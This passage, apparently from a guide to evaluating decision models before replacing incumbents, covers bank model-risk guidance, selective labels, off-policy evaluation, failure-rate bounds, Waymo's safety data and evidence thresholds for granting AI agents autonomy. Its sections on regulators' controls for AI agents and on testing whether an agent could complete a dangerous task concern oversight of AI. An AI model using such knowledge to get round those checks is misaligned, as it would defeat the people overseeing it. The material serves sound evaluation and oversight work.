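Calibration is often the easier fault to repair. Multiplying every forecast from the adjusted model by 800/560, or 1.43, would give 29, 66, 114, 200 and 391 expected defaults in the five groups, very close to the actual numbers. The AUROC would stay the same, because the forecasts would keep their order. But the factor comes from the same 20,000 loans, so the bank has to test the corrected model on later ones. The factor might also be wrong in another year. If the developers trained the adjusted model on years with few defaults, the 1.43 may largely reflect how much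 worse this year was.

The improvement in ranking could still be luck, and a *paired* comparison can check this. Suppose the bank wants to know how many defaulters each model put in its riskiest fifth. Both models caught 320 of them, only the adjusted model caught 70, only the original caught 40, and neither caught the other 370. The adjusted model's advantage is 30 out of 800, or 3.75 percentage points. With b = 70, c = 40 and n = 800:

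standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √108.9 / 800 = 1.3 percentage points

The 95% interval for the advantage, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 1.2 to 6.3 points. If the bank had treated the two results as though they came from different borrowers, the interval would have run from −1.1 to 8.6 points, and the bank could not have ruled out that the models were equally good. Pairing helps because the 690 defaulters that both models caught or both missed add nothing to the difference, just as the requests with matching decisions cancelled out at the refund desk.

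A bank can get a paired interval for the AUROC too. It draws 20,000 loans at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' AUROCs on those loans. It repeats this a thousand times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if defaults were independent. When a large local employer closes, many borrowers default together, and a single year of loans contains few such shocks. The sample also leaves out applicants the bank refused, because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid.

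Given these results, the bank should correct the adjusted model and test it again before the switch. The supervisors wanted people with no stake in the result to do the validation because, as the OCC observed, the people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A lending department, for example, would be slow to complain about a model that predicted 560 defaults instead of 780, since the lower figure would allow more loans at lower rates.

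### Benchmarks and overrides

While a bank waits for outcomes, it can compare a model's forecasts with others, which the supervisors called benchmarking. For a credit model, the benchmark might be a model from an outside company or data from a credit bureau. For pricing a complicated security, it might be a more accurate model that takes too long to run every day.

A benchmark is only another prediction, so a difference between it and the bank's model does not prove that the model is wrong. The OCC told banks to investigate the cause of such differences. It counted a close match as evidence in the model's favour, but warned that a match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

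In the example, suppose an outside company had trained its model on the same calm years and expected 570 defaults. The two forecasts would have been within 2% of each other, but 800 borrowers would still have defaulted. This is the problem of shared errors again, and it is worse for credit models because many lenders buy the same data and went through the same recessions.

Overrides, in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's recommendation, are another early source of evidence. The OCC treated overrides as a sign that the model had limitations, and told banks to record the reasons and track how the overridden cases turned out. If staff override a model often, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

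Suppose loan officers approved 400 applicants whom the original model would have refused, and the model predicted that 48 of them would default. If only 20 do, the officers used information that the model lacked, and the developers should find out what it was. If 50 do, the overrides cost the bank money. It is harder to judge cases where officers refused applicants whom the model would have approved, because those applicants have no loans to default on.

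Overrides also complicate the choice of baseline. The bank's real decisions came from the original model and the bank's officers together, so an adjusted model that beats the original's raw forecasts might still do worse than the original with overrides. A bank with good records can score all three.

### Slow outcomes and fast ones

Some forecasts take years to check. The supervisors still wanted banks to back-test models with long horizons, and to supplement those tests with "early warning" measures that start very soon after a model goes into use and with analysis of the trend over time.

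A lender could count the borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. This is quick, but an early missed payment is different from a default. Some people miss a first payment because they entered the wrong bank details, while others pay for ten months and then lose their jobs. Before relying on the early measure, the lender should use older loans to check how many eventual defaulters missed an early payment, and whether the model that better ranked borrowers by their risk of missing an early payment also better ranked them by their risk of default.

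The supervisors wrote as if the model would already be making decisions when the first warnings came in. In shadow mode, a bank can collect the same warnings before it lets the model make decisions, because early missed payments on existing loans are just as useful for scoring a model that did not approve them.

Trading gives much faster feedback. A bank's value-at-risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of days. If the share is 1%, that means two or three days in a trading year of 250. The OCC used value-at-risk as its example of back-testing and told banks to look at more than the number of days when losses exceeded the forecast. If two models each had three such days in a year, but one model's three fell in the same week, that model was probably too slow to react when the market became more volatile.

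### Champions and challengers

Bankers usually call the model in use the *champion* and the alternatives they score beside it *challengers*. The terms mean the same as incumbent and candidate, except that a bank may keep challengers running for years without planning to replace the champion. Long-running challengers help to explain a fall in the champion's performance. If they get worse at the same time, the borrowers or the economy have probably changed, but if only the champion gets worse, the fault is more likely to be in the model or its data.

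The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, suggests in a footnote to its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) that a retired model can serve as a challenger. This takes little work, because the code already exists, and it shows whether the replacement still performs better than the old model.

The more challengers a bank tests, the more likely it is that one will beat the champion by luck. If ten challengers are all exactly as good as the champion, and the bank's test gives each a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by accident, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 22%. The bank should therefore test the winner again on later loans before promoting it. The problem is much worse for trading firms, which can try thousands of strategies on the same price history.

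Some lenders also use "champion and challenger" for a live test in which the challenger decides a small random share of applications. Under the definitions used here, that is a canary release. It is riskier, but it is the only version in which the bank sees the results of the challenger's own approvals.

### The American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 text. The new text is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

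The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer describes parallel outcomes analysis, though it keeps two paragraphs on outcomes analysis in general. Banks still compare a model's outputs with real-world outcomes, and may need to adjust or rebuild a model whose errors repeatedly exceed the bank's own limits. A law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists early-warning measures, the analysis of overrides and specific benchmarking procedures among the other things the supervisors dropped.

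They also stated that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs its models in an unsafe way. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. Those complaints are a fair reason to loosen the rules on paperwork and fixed review cycles, but a weaker reason to drop parallel outcomes analysis, which needs little more than the two models' forecasts and the actual outcomes. Banks can still do this analysis, but a validator who wants to delay a launch can no longer cite the old passage on it.

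The new text does not cover generative AI (programs that produce text or other content) or AI agents, which the supervisors called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for these themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. As of 12 June they had only announced the plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there is no sign they have published the request since.

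By October, supervisors were asking banks how they limit, approve and audit what AI agents do, according to people quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents but creates no new requirements for banks. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) highlights measures such as limits on an agent's permissions, human approval of important decisions, records that let a bank reconstruct what an agent did, and procedures for suspending it. Such records would also let a bank score an agent's past decisions once the outcomes were known.

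### The British rule

Parallel outcomes analysis is still in force in Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) principles, known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Amendments in April 2026 changed only a paragraph on when newly approved banks must comply (PRA, *Appendices to LIAF01/26*, 2026). The principles apply to any technology, and their definition of a model includes those with qualitative output (PRA, 2023), so a bank could not easily argue that an AI system falls outside them.

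The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 mentions the method twice. It expects a bank that makes a material change to a model to compare the outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. It also describes using the method during routine monitoring to decide whether to include new data when recalibrating the model.

The first expectation also covers models that update themselves, where many small adjustments can add up to a material change without anyone deciding to replace the model. The bank then has no obvious earlier version to compare with, so it has to save a copy of the model at fixed intervals and use both the saved copy and the current model to score new cases.

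## Outcomes the incumbent's decisions hide

The refund desk's records have the same gap as the bank's, which leave out the applicants it refused. Suppose the shop has no reviewers and simply waits six months, by which time its own checks have exposed the false claims among the refunds it paid. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Requests | Refund paid | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 7,700 | Yes | 308 |
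| Only the staff approve | 300 | Yes | 92 |
| Only the candidate approves | 800 | No | Unknown |
| Both refuse | 1,200 | No | Unknown |

The staff approved 8,000 requests, of which 400, or 5%, were false. The candidate would have approved 8,500, including 800 that the staff refused. Of the other 7,700, 308 were false. The candidate's fraud rate would therefore be 3.6% (308 / 8,500) if all 800 were honest and 13.0% (1,108 / 8,500) if all were false. The staff's 5% lies within that range, so the trial doesn't show which has the lower fraud rate. A trial with ten times as many requests would leave the range just as wide.

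Scoring the candidate only on the requests the shop paid leaves out every request that the staff refused and the candidate would have approved. The candidate looks clearly better than the staff on the paid requests, where it would have approved 7,700, of which 4.0% were false.

The incumbent's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named *selective labels*. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, and a hospital learns whether a patient's arteries are blocked only if a doctor orders a test.

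The size of the problem depends on how often the candidate approves what the incumbent refuses. If the refund program had approved only 80 such requests instead of 800, its fraud rate would have been 4.99% even with all 80 false (388 / 7,780), and the shop could have ranked it ahead of the staff without more information. The shop should try this worst-case calculation first. If that doesn't show which is better, the shop needs either an assumption about the refused requests or a way to observe some of them.

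### Treating refused cases like similar approved ones

The simplest assumption is that a refused request would have turned out like an approved one with the same recorded details. For each of the 800, the shop looks up approved requests for similar products and amounts from customers with similar histories. If 7% of those were false, the shop would expect 56 false claims among the 800, and the candidate's fraud rate would be (308 + 56) / 8,500, or 4.3%.

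This works if the record contains everything that influenced both the staff's decision and the outcome. Statisticians then call the missing outcomes *missing at random*, given the recorded details. It fails if the staff refused some of the 800 because the customer's story changed on the telephone and nobody recorded the change. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, judges release young defendants mainly when their families come to court, but the data do not record who came. The released young defendants mostly stay out of trouble, so a model trained on their outcomes rates young defendants as safe, including those whose families did not come.

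Missing information can make a model rank cases worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts get too little blood. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only by catheterisation, in which they thread a tube to the heart's arteries. In one hospital's emergency data, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation, while 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among the untested patients, they ranked the risk of a serious heart event or death within 30 days worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478.

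An invented example shows how looking only at tested patients can reverse a ranking of risk. Take 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, of whom 50 have a blockage that the ECG does not show. Doctors test 45 of those 50 because their other symptoms are worrying, along with 40 of the 950 patients without a blockage. Take another 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, of whom 300 have a blockage, and suppose doctors test nine in ten of the 1,000 regardless of their other symptoms. Among the tested patients, about 53% of those with a normal ECG have a blockage, compared with about 30% of those with an abnormal one, although the true rate in the normal group is only 5%.

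| ECG tracing | Blockage among tested patients | Blockage among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 of 85 (53%) | 5 of 915 (0.5%) |
| Abnormal | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on the tested patients' ECGs would rate a normal tracing as more dangerous than an abnormal one, which is badly wrong for patients who weren't tested.

The two AUROC ranges in the heart study measure different outcomes, and heart events are an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. But these differences can't explain the whole reversal. The researchers used data from a hospital in Chongqing to train models on kinds of heart attack that usually show on an ECG. These models reached AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and heart events. A model trained to find unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached only 0.310. Of the tenth of patients this model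 rated lowest-risk, 34.3% had a heart event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest-risk.

A silent trial that scored the failed models only on catheterised patients would have looked successful. Whether that matters depends on which patients the hospital plans to use the models on. *AI as an intervention* discusses a similar model that reads ECGs for structural heart disease, which doctors confirm with an ultrasound scan. If the hospital runs the model only on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered the scan, the trial results apply to them, and the model can save some unnecessary scans. But the model then can't find patients whom doctors overlook, which is the more valuable use.

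### Using the most lenient decision-maker

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to compare the candidate with human decision-makers without guessing the outcomes of refused cases. Their method, *contraction*, relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose the refund desk assigns requests at random, and Ann and Ben have each handled 1,000. Ann approved 900, of which 63 were false, and Ben approved 800, of which 40 were false.

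1. Take the 900 requests that Ann approved, whose outcomes the shop knows.
2. Have the candidate rank them by risk and refuse the 100 it rates worst, which leaves 800, as many as Ben approved.
3. Count the false claims among those 800 and compare the number with Ben's.

If 30 false claims remain, the candidate has paid 30 false claims per 1,000 requests, compared with Ben's 40, for the same number of approvals. The batches are comparable because the desk assigned them at random, and the comparison doesn't require knowing why Ben refused any request.

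The method cannot test a candidate that approves more than Ann's 90%. It also keeps Ann's 100 refusals, some of which the candidate might have approved, so the result strictly describes a candidate that reviews Ann's approvals and can only refuse more requests. This matters less the closer Ann comes to approving everything. The comparison uses only one person's cases, and with 1,000 requests each, a gap of 10 false claims is about what chance produces. The comparison is invalid if the desk gives Ann the regular customers. The method also cannot be used if the incumbent is a single program, because there is no more lenient decision-maker whose approvals would supply the missing outcomes.

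In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to bail in New York City. They used 758,027 decisions on defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about three-quarters of these defendants. The researchers trained a program on what the released defendants did, using only information the judges had at the hearing. The main outcome was whether the defendant came back to court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

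The most solid result uses only the observed outcomes of defendants whom judges released, so it requires no assumption about those they jailed. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court.

The best-known figures come from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. If the program had decided whom to release, crime (which in the main analysis meant failing to return to court) could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed but the program would have released. They started from the outcomes of similar defendants who had been released, then repeated the calculation assuming the jailed ones were riskier.

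They also ran a check called contraction. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the program choose which of them to jail as well, and compare the result with that of stricter judges. This comparison supports the program's choice of whom else to jail, but it gives little evidence about releasing people whom even a lenient judge would have jailed.

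Judges may also have aims that the data do not record, such as protecting a victim. A later paper by Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, allowed for this and estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* wrongly reported this as algorithms being 20% more accurate, when the figure is a share of judges. Rambachan warned that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, since that depends on what the courts want to achieve.

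### Putting limits on what the record leaves out

Between knowing nothing about the refused cases and assuming that they match the approved ones there is a middle course, which is to state how different they could be. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this into a general method. For requests with the same recorded details x,

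share false among all = share false among approved + (share refused) × d(x)

where d(x) is the difference between the false-claim rates of refused and approved requests. Setting d(x) to zero gives the assumption of the previous method. Letting it take any possible value gives the range of 3.6% to 13.0%. A useful choice in between is to suppose that refused requests are at least as likely to be false as similar approved ones, but at most Γ times as likely.

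| Γ | False among the 800, at most | Candidate's fraud rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 112 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 168 | 5.6% |

The candidate stays ahead of the staff's 5% as long as Γ is below about 2.1, which gives the desk's managers a specific threshold to debate. The staff had some reason for refusing each of the 800 requests, so a ratio above two would not be surprising, and a careful manager would not conclude from this evidence that the candidate is better.

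Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third ended in a loan. In the rest, the bank said no or the applicant did not take the offer. They built a simple risk score whose AUROC was 0.637 if the applicants without loans resembled the borrowers. If those applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUROC could be between 0.575 and 0.705, a range from nearly useless to fair.

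Some conclusions were more robust. The score's errors were larger for people with below-median incomes, and this held unless the missing applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

Other data can narrow the range. A bank may know whether a refused applicant later defaulted on a credit card. It can use this as a stand-in for loan default if card defaults predict loan defaults equally well among refused and accepted applicants, which it can't check directly. Differences in leniency between reviewers can also help. Ann's 1,000 requests contained at least 63 false claims and at most 163, the total if every claim she refused was false. Ben's contained between 40 and 240. Because the desk assigned the requests at random, both batches should contain about the same number of false claims, so Ann's range applies to Ben's batch as well. Apart from chance variation,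 between 23 and 123 of the 200 claims he refused were therefore false, and at least 77 of the customers he turned away were honest.

Bounds can also settle a comparison outright. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of decision rules that cannot be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for another or treating the groups less equally. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates, and make no assumption about why outcomes are missing.

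Even so, the paper's method can sometimes show that an existing rule falls short of the frontier, whatever the hidden outcomes are. In that case, it also yields a single replacement rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Identifying the frontier exactly requires outcomes to be missing at random and every kind of case to have some chance of approval. The paper is a preliminary draft without an empirical application, so nobody yet knows how often real data would be enough to show that a rule falls short.

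### Weighting the cases that came through

If the incumbent sometimes approves a kind of case and sometimes refuses it, the approved ones can stand in for the refused ones. This is the basis of *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one decision rule would perform from data gathered under another. Let p(x) be the probability that the incumbent makes the decision it made in case x. The inverse-weighting estimate for the candidate is

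estimated average outcome = (1 / n) × sum of Y(x, I(x)) / p(x), over the cases where C(x) = I(x)

where n counts all the cases, including those on which the two disagree. A case that the incumbent had a one-in-four chance of approving counts four times, to make up for the three like it that the incumbent refused.

Suppose a candidate would approve every request in two classes, and the outcome of interest is whether a claim is false.

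| Class | Requests | Chance that staff approve | Approved | False among approved | Weight | Estimated false if all approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap items | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
| Expensive items | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 1,400 | | 900 | 39 | | 90 |

Of the approved requests, 4.3% were false, but the estimate for the candidate is higher, at 90 / 1,400, or 6.4%, because the approved requests include too few expensive items.

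The formula fails when the incumbent always makes the same decision on a type of request. If the shop has a rule against refunds above £500, those requests have no chance of approval, so there are no approved requests to weight and the formula would divide by zero. A tiny chance is nearly as bad, because if the staff approve one such request in 200, each approved request counts as 200 and a single false claim can decide the result.

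De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels make this failure likely, because people refuse cases when they predict a bad outcome and so never approve the clearest ones. They propose trusting the experts' decisions on cases where the experts are consistent, which leaves only the other cases to be weighted. But a trial that does this can never show that the candidate beats the experts on those consistent cases.

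When the incumbent is a program with fixed rules, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the estimate covers only the cases on which both sides agree and leaves out the 800 disputed requests. Decisions by human staff do vary, but often for reasons that the record omits, such as a telephone call. p(x) is then wrong, because requests that look alike on the record had different probabilities of the same decision. Off-policy evaluation needs an incumbent whose decisions vary and a record of everything that caused the variation, and few incumbents meet both conditions.

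Schubert and colleagues tested the second requirement in a simulation of selective testing. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's input alone, left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378. Weighting by the true chances, which also depended on a clinical sign hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638, but real hospitals do not know the true chances.

The *doubly robust* form combines weighting with prediction. A model predicts the outcome of every case, and the shop corrects the predicted total using the model's weighted errors on the cases with known outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 12% of the 400 expensive requests are false, which is 48 in total and 12 among the 100 approved. If 15 of the approved requests turn out to be false, the model's prediction was 3 too low. Each approved request has a weight of four, so the shop adds 12 to the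 total and estimates 60 false requests. The result is right if either the predictions or the approval chances are right, and it is usually less noisy than weighting alone. The method still needs a complete record and a chance of approval above zero.

*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials, and finds that people who build medical AI seldom know or use it. Statisticians are still improving the tools. In the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replace some of the usual rules of thumb with more rigorous estimates.

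### Letting some refused cases through at random

The direct way to learn the outcomes of cases the incumbent refuses is to approve a small random share of them and see what happens. Payment companies have done this with transactions their fraud software would have blocked, because they can't otherwise tell whether a blocked payment was genuine.

At the refund desk, suppose the shop picks 200 of the 800 disputed requests at random and pays them, and 50 turn out to be false. Because the shop paid one in four, the estimate for all 800 is four times that number, or 200 false claims. The candidate's estimated fraud rate is then (308 + 200) / 8,500, or 6.0%, plus or minus about half a percentage point. That is higher than the staff's rate, although the comparison with similar approved requests had put the candidate ahead.

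An unrecorded telephone call can't distort this result, because a lottery chose the requests and the shop knows the odds. The lottery has to come after the staff have decided, and the staff should not know which requests will win. The candidate also has to process its copy immediately, so that the shop knows which refused requests the candidate would have approved. Strictly speaking, those 200 requests have left shadow mode, because the shop carried out the candidate's decision on them.

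The experiment's 50 false refunds cost the shop £2,000, at the earlier figure of £40 each. It shows that three-quarters of the disputed customers were honest. At the earlier figure of £100 for each honest customer turned away, the candidate's decisions on the 1,100 disputed requests would cost £28,800 and the staff's would cost £63,680. The candidate would again save the shop money, which the shop could not have learned from the paid requests alone.

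The shop can reduce the cost by varying the probability of payment with the size of the claim. It might pay 40% of small disputed claims and 5% of large ones, then weight the paid claims by 2.5 and 20 respectively. The large claims then add most of the noise. But if the shop excludes claims above some amount from these random payments, it learns nothing about them.

Whether such a lottery is acceptable depends largely on who bears the loss. A shop that pays a false claim loses its own money, and customers who lose the draw get the answer they would have got without it. A payment company that lets a suspect transaction through may expose a cardholder to theft, so it should cap the amounts and repay any victim at once. A bank that lends to someone it expects to default may leave that person with debts and a damaged credit record. With bail, the people at risk include victims who never agreed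 to take part, and a court could hardly use a lottery to release defendants it considers dangerous. Differences between judges are probably the best evidence available for bail decisions.

Random testing is acceptable for some medical procedures but not others. Few doctors would catheterise patients at random, but a hospital could offer a harmless ultrasound scan to a random sample of the patients whom a model flags but doctors have not referred.

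How long to keep accepting applicants to gather such evidence depends partly on how much future rewards count. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyzes a simplified case in which all applicants look alike and the decider gains something from each success and loses something on each failure. If later rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy is to accept everyone until the success rate falls below a threshold, then stop permanently, since no new outcomes arrive to correct a mistake. The threshold starts low because early acceptances also provide information, and it rises as evidence accumulates. If the decider instead cares only about the average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always accepts some applicants, however bad the record so far.

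Wei also describes a result by Kilbertus and colleagues. When a system applies a fixed cut-off, the best policy can be impossible to find from the resulting data, but it can be found if the system approves every kind of case with some probability. Once the candidate is in charge, its refusals will hide outcomes just as the staff's did, so the organization has a reason to keep approving a small random share of the cases the candidate would refuse.

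## How long the trial must run

A shadow run can also mislead if it ends too soon. Suppose the shop can see every outcome, and the refund program makes no serious mistake in twenty working days, such as refunding ten times what the customer paid, though it still makes the ordinary errors that reviewers found on about 7% of requests. A program that makes the serious mistake once in every 5,000 requests on average would still have a 14% chance of getting through 10,000 requests without making it.

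### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a failure on any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The shop wants the largest p that fits its clean record, and it can rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. At the boundary,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

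p ≈ 3 / n

After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that no patient had during a trial. The approximation is good even for small trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% under the rule.

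For the refund desk, 10,000 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. A clean trial of n cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, and so with about three failures in the next n cases. If the shop can tolerate one such failure in 100,000 requests, it needs about 300,000 clean cases. At 500 a day, that takes 600 working days.

A single failure makes the trial much longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so the 600-day trial grows to about 950 days and then 1,260. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same pattern for an easier target, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The tester needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

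### Failures that nobody would notice

A case counts towards n only if someone would have noticed a failure in it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the shop's reviewers check a random 500 of the 10,000 requests and find no failures, n is 500 and the bound is 0.6%, twenty times the bound for all 10,000. If they look at every request but would catch only one failure in four, n is effectively 2,500 and the bound is 0.12%.

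Failures are harder to notice in shadow mode than in live use, because nobody outside the shop sees the candidate's decisions. If it calculates a tenth of the right refund, for example, the customer never receives that amount and so can't complain. The shop has to rely on comparing the candidate's decisions with the staff's, which misses any mistake that both make.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

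Driving shows how large n can get. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe. They wrote the rule in terms of reliability R, the chance of getting through a mile without a failure, and confidence C:

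C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars complete at least 99.9999989% of their miles without a death, they would have to drive 275 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

This is the shortest possible test, because it assumes no deaths. It also shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, testers need enough failures to measure the gap. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the lower rate of the cars, the number of miles is

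n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The first number in the bracket sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
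| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. The formula squares the gap between the cars' death rate and that of human drivers, so if the cars were only 5% safer, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety and that testers would need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. The human death rate has also changed over time, falling since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

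At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the top row. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death during those miles, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this was the only death, the upper bound is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, too high to show that the cars match the 2013 human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that Waymo has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

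Less severe crashes are frequent enough to measure, and the gap is much wider than 20%. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies about 3 crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 58, a difference far too large for chance. Both comparisons are Waymo's own and depend on how it adjusts the benchmark for the streets its cars use. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, supports the main finding, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people.

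Unnoticed failures affect the human side of this comparison too. The US road safety agency estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its injury figure, but not in its figure for serious injuries. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that the current system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

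Waymo gathered this evidence from the 271 million miles its cars drove themselves, not from a shadow run, in which a person would have been driving. For rare and severe failures, a shadow run can screen out bad candidates, but most of the evidence that a good candidate is safe has to come from live use or from tests that concentrate on dangerous situations.

### Promotion after thirty decisions

Published rules for giving AI agents more authority usually require far fewer cases. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers for agents that help release software. An agent that only makes recommendations may act with human approval once it has been 85% accurate over 30 decisions. It may act alone within narrow limits after people have approved 90% of 50 actions, and more freely after a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

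Eighty-five per cent of 30 is 25.5, so the agent needs 26 correct decisions.

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 26 correct in 30 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 10% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 90% | 82% |

If an agent needs 26 correct out of 30 to pass, one that is 75% accurate will pass about one time in ten, and one that is 90% accurate will fail nearly one time in five. The 95% lower bound on accuracy is 72% for a score of 26 out of 30 and about 80% for 45 out of 50, the minimum at the next step. A run of 100 deployments without a policy violation is still consistent with a violation rate of almost 3%, or about two violations a week for a company that releases software ten times a day.

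The early thresholds are less reckless than they look, because a person still approves every action at the second tier, and an agent that is right 75% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting 45 out of 50 right. The last step is harder to defend, since it removes that approval while there is still little evidence about serious failures. In their case study, Baqar and colleagues moved the agents up on a schedule instead, with two weeks at each of the first two tiers and four weeks at the third. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", so the study cannot show whether the thresholds work.

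An agent that can keep trying needs even more evidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task with several stages. Testers start the agent at each stage in turn and record whether it gets through. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The testers want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task in live use is at most 1%. The results support that claim for up to 169 live attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in live use than in the test.

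### Comparing two systems on the same cases

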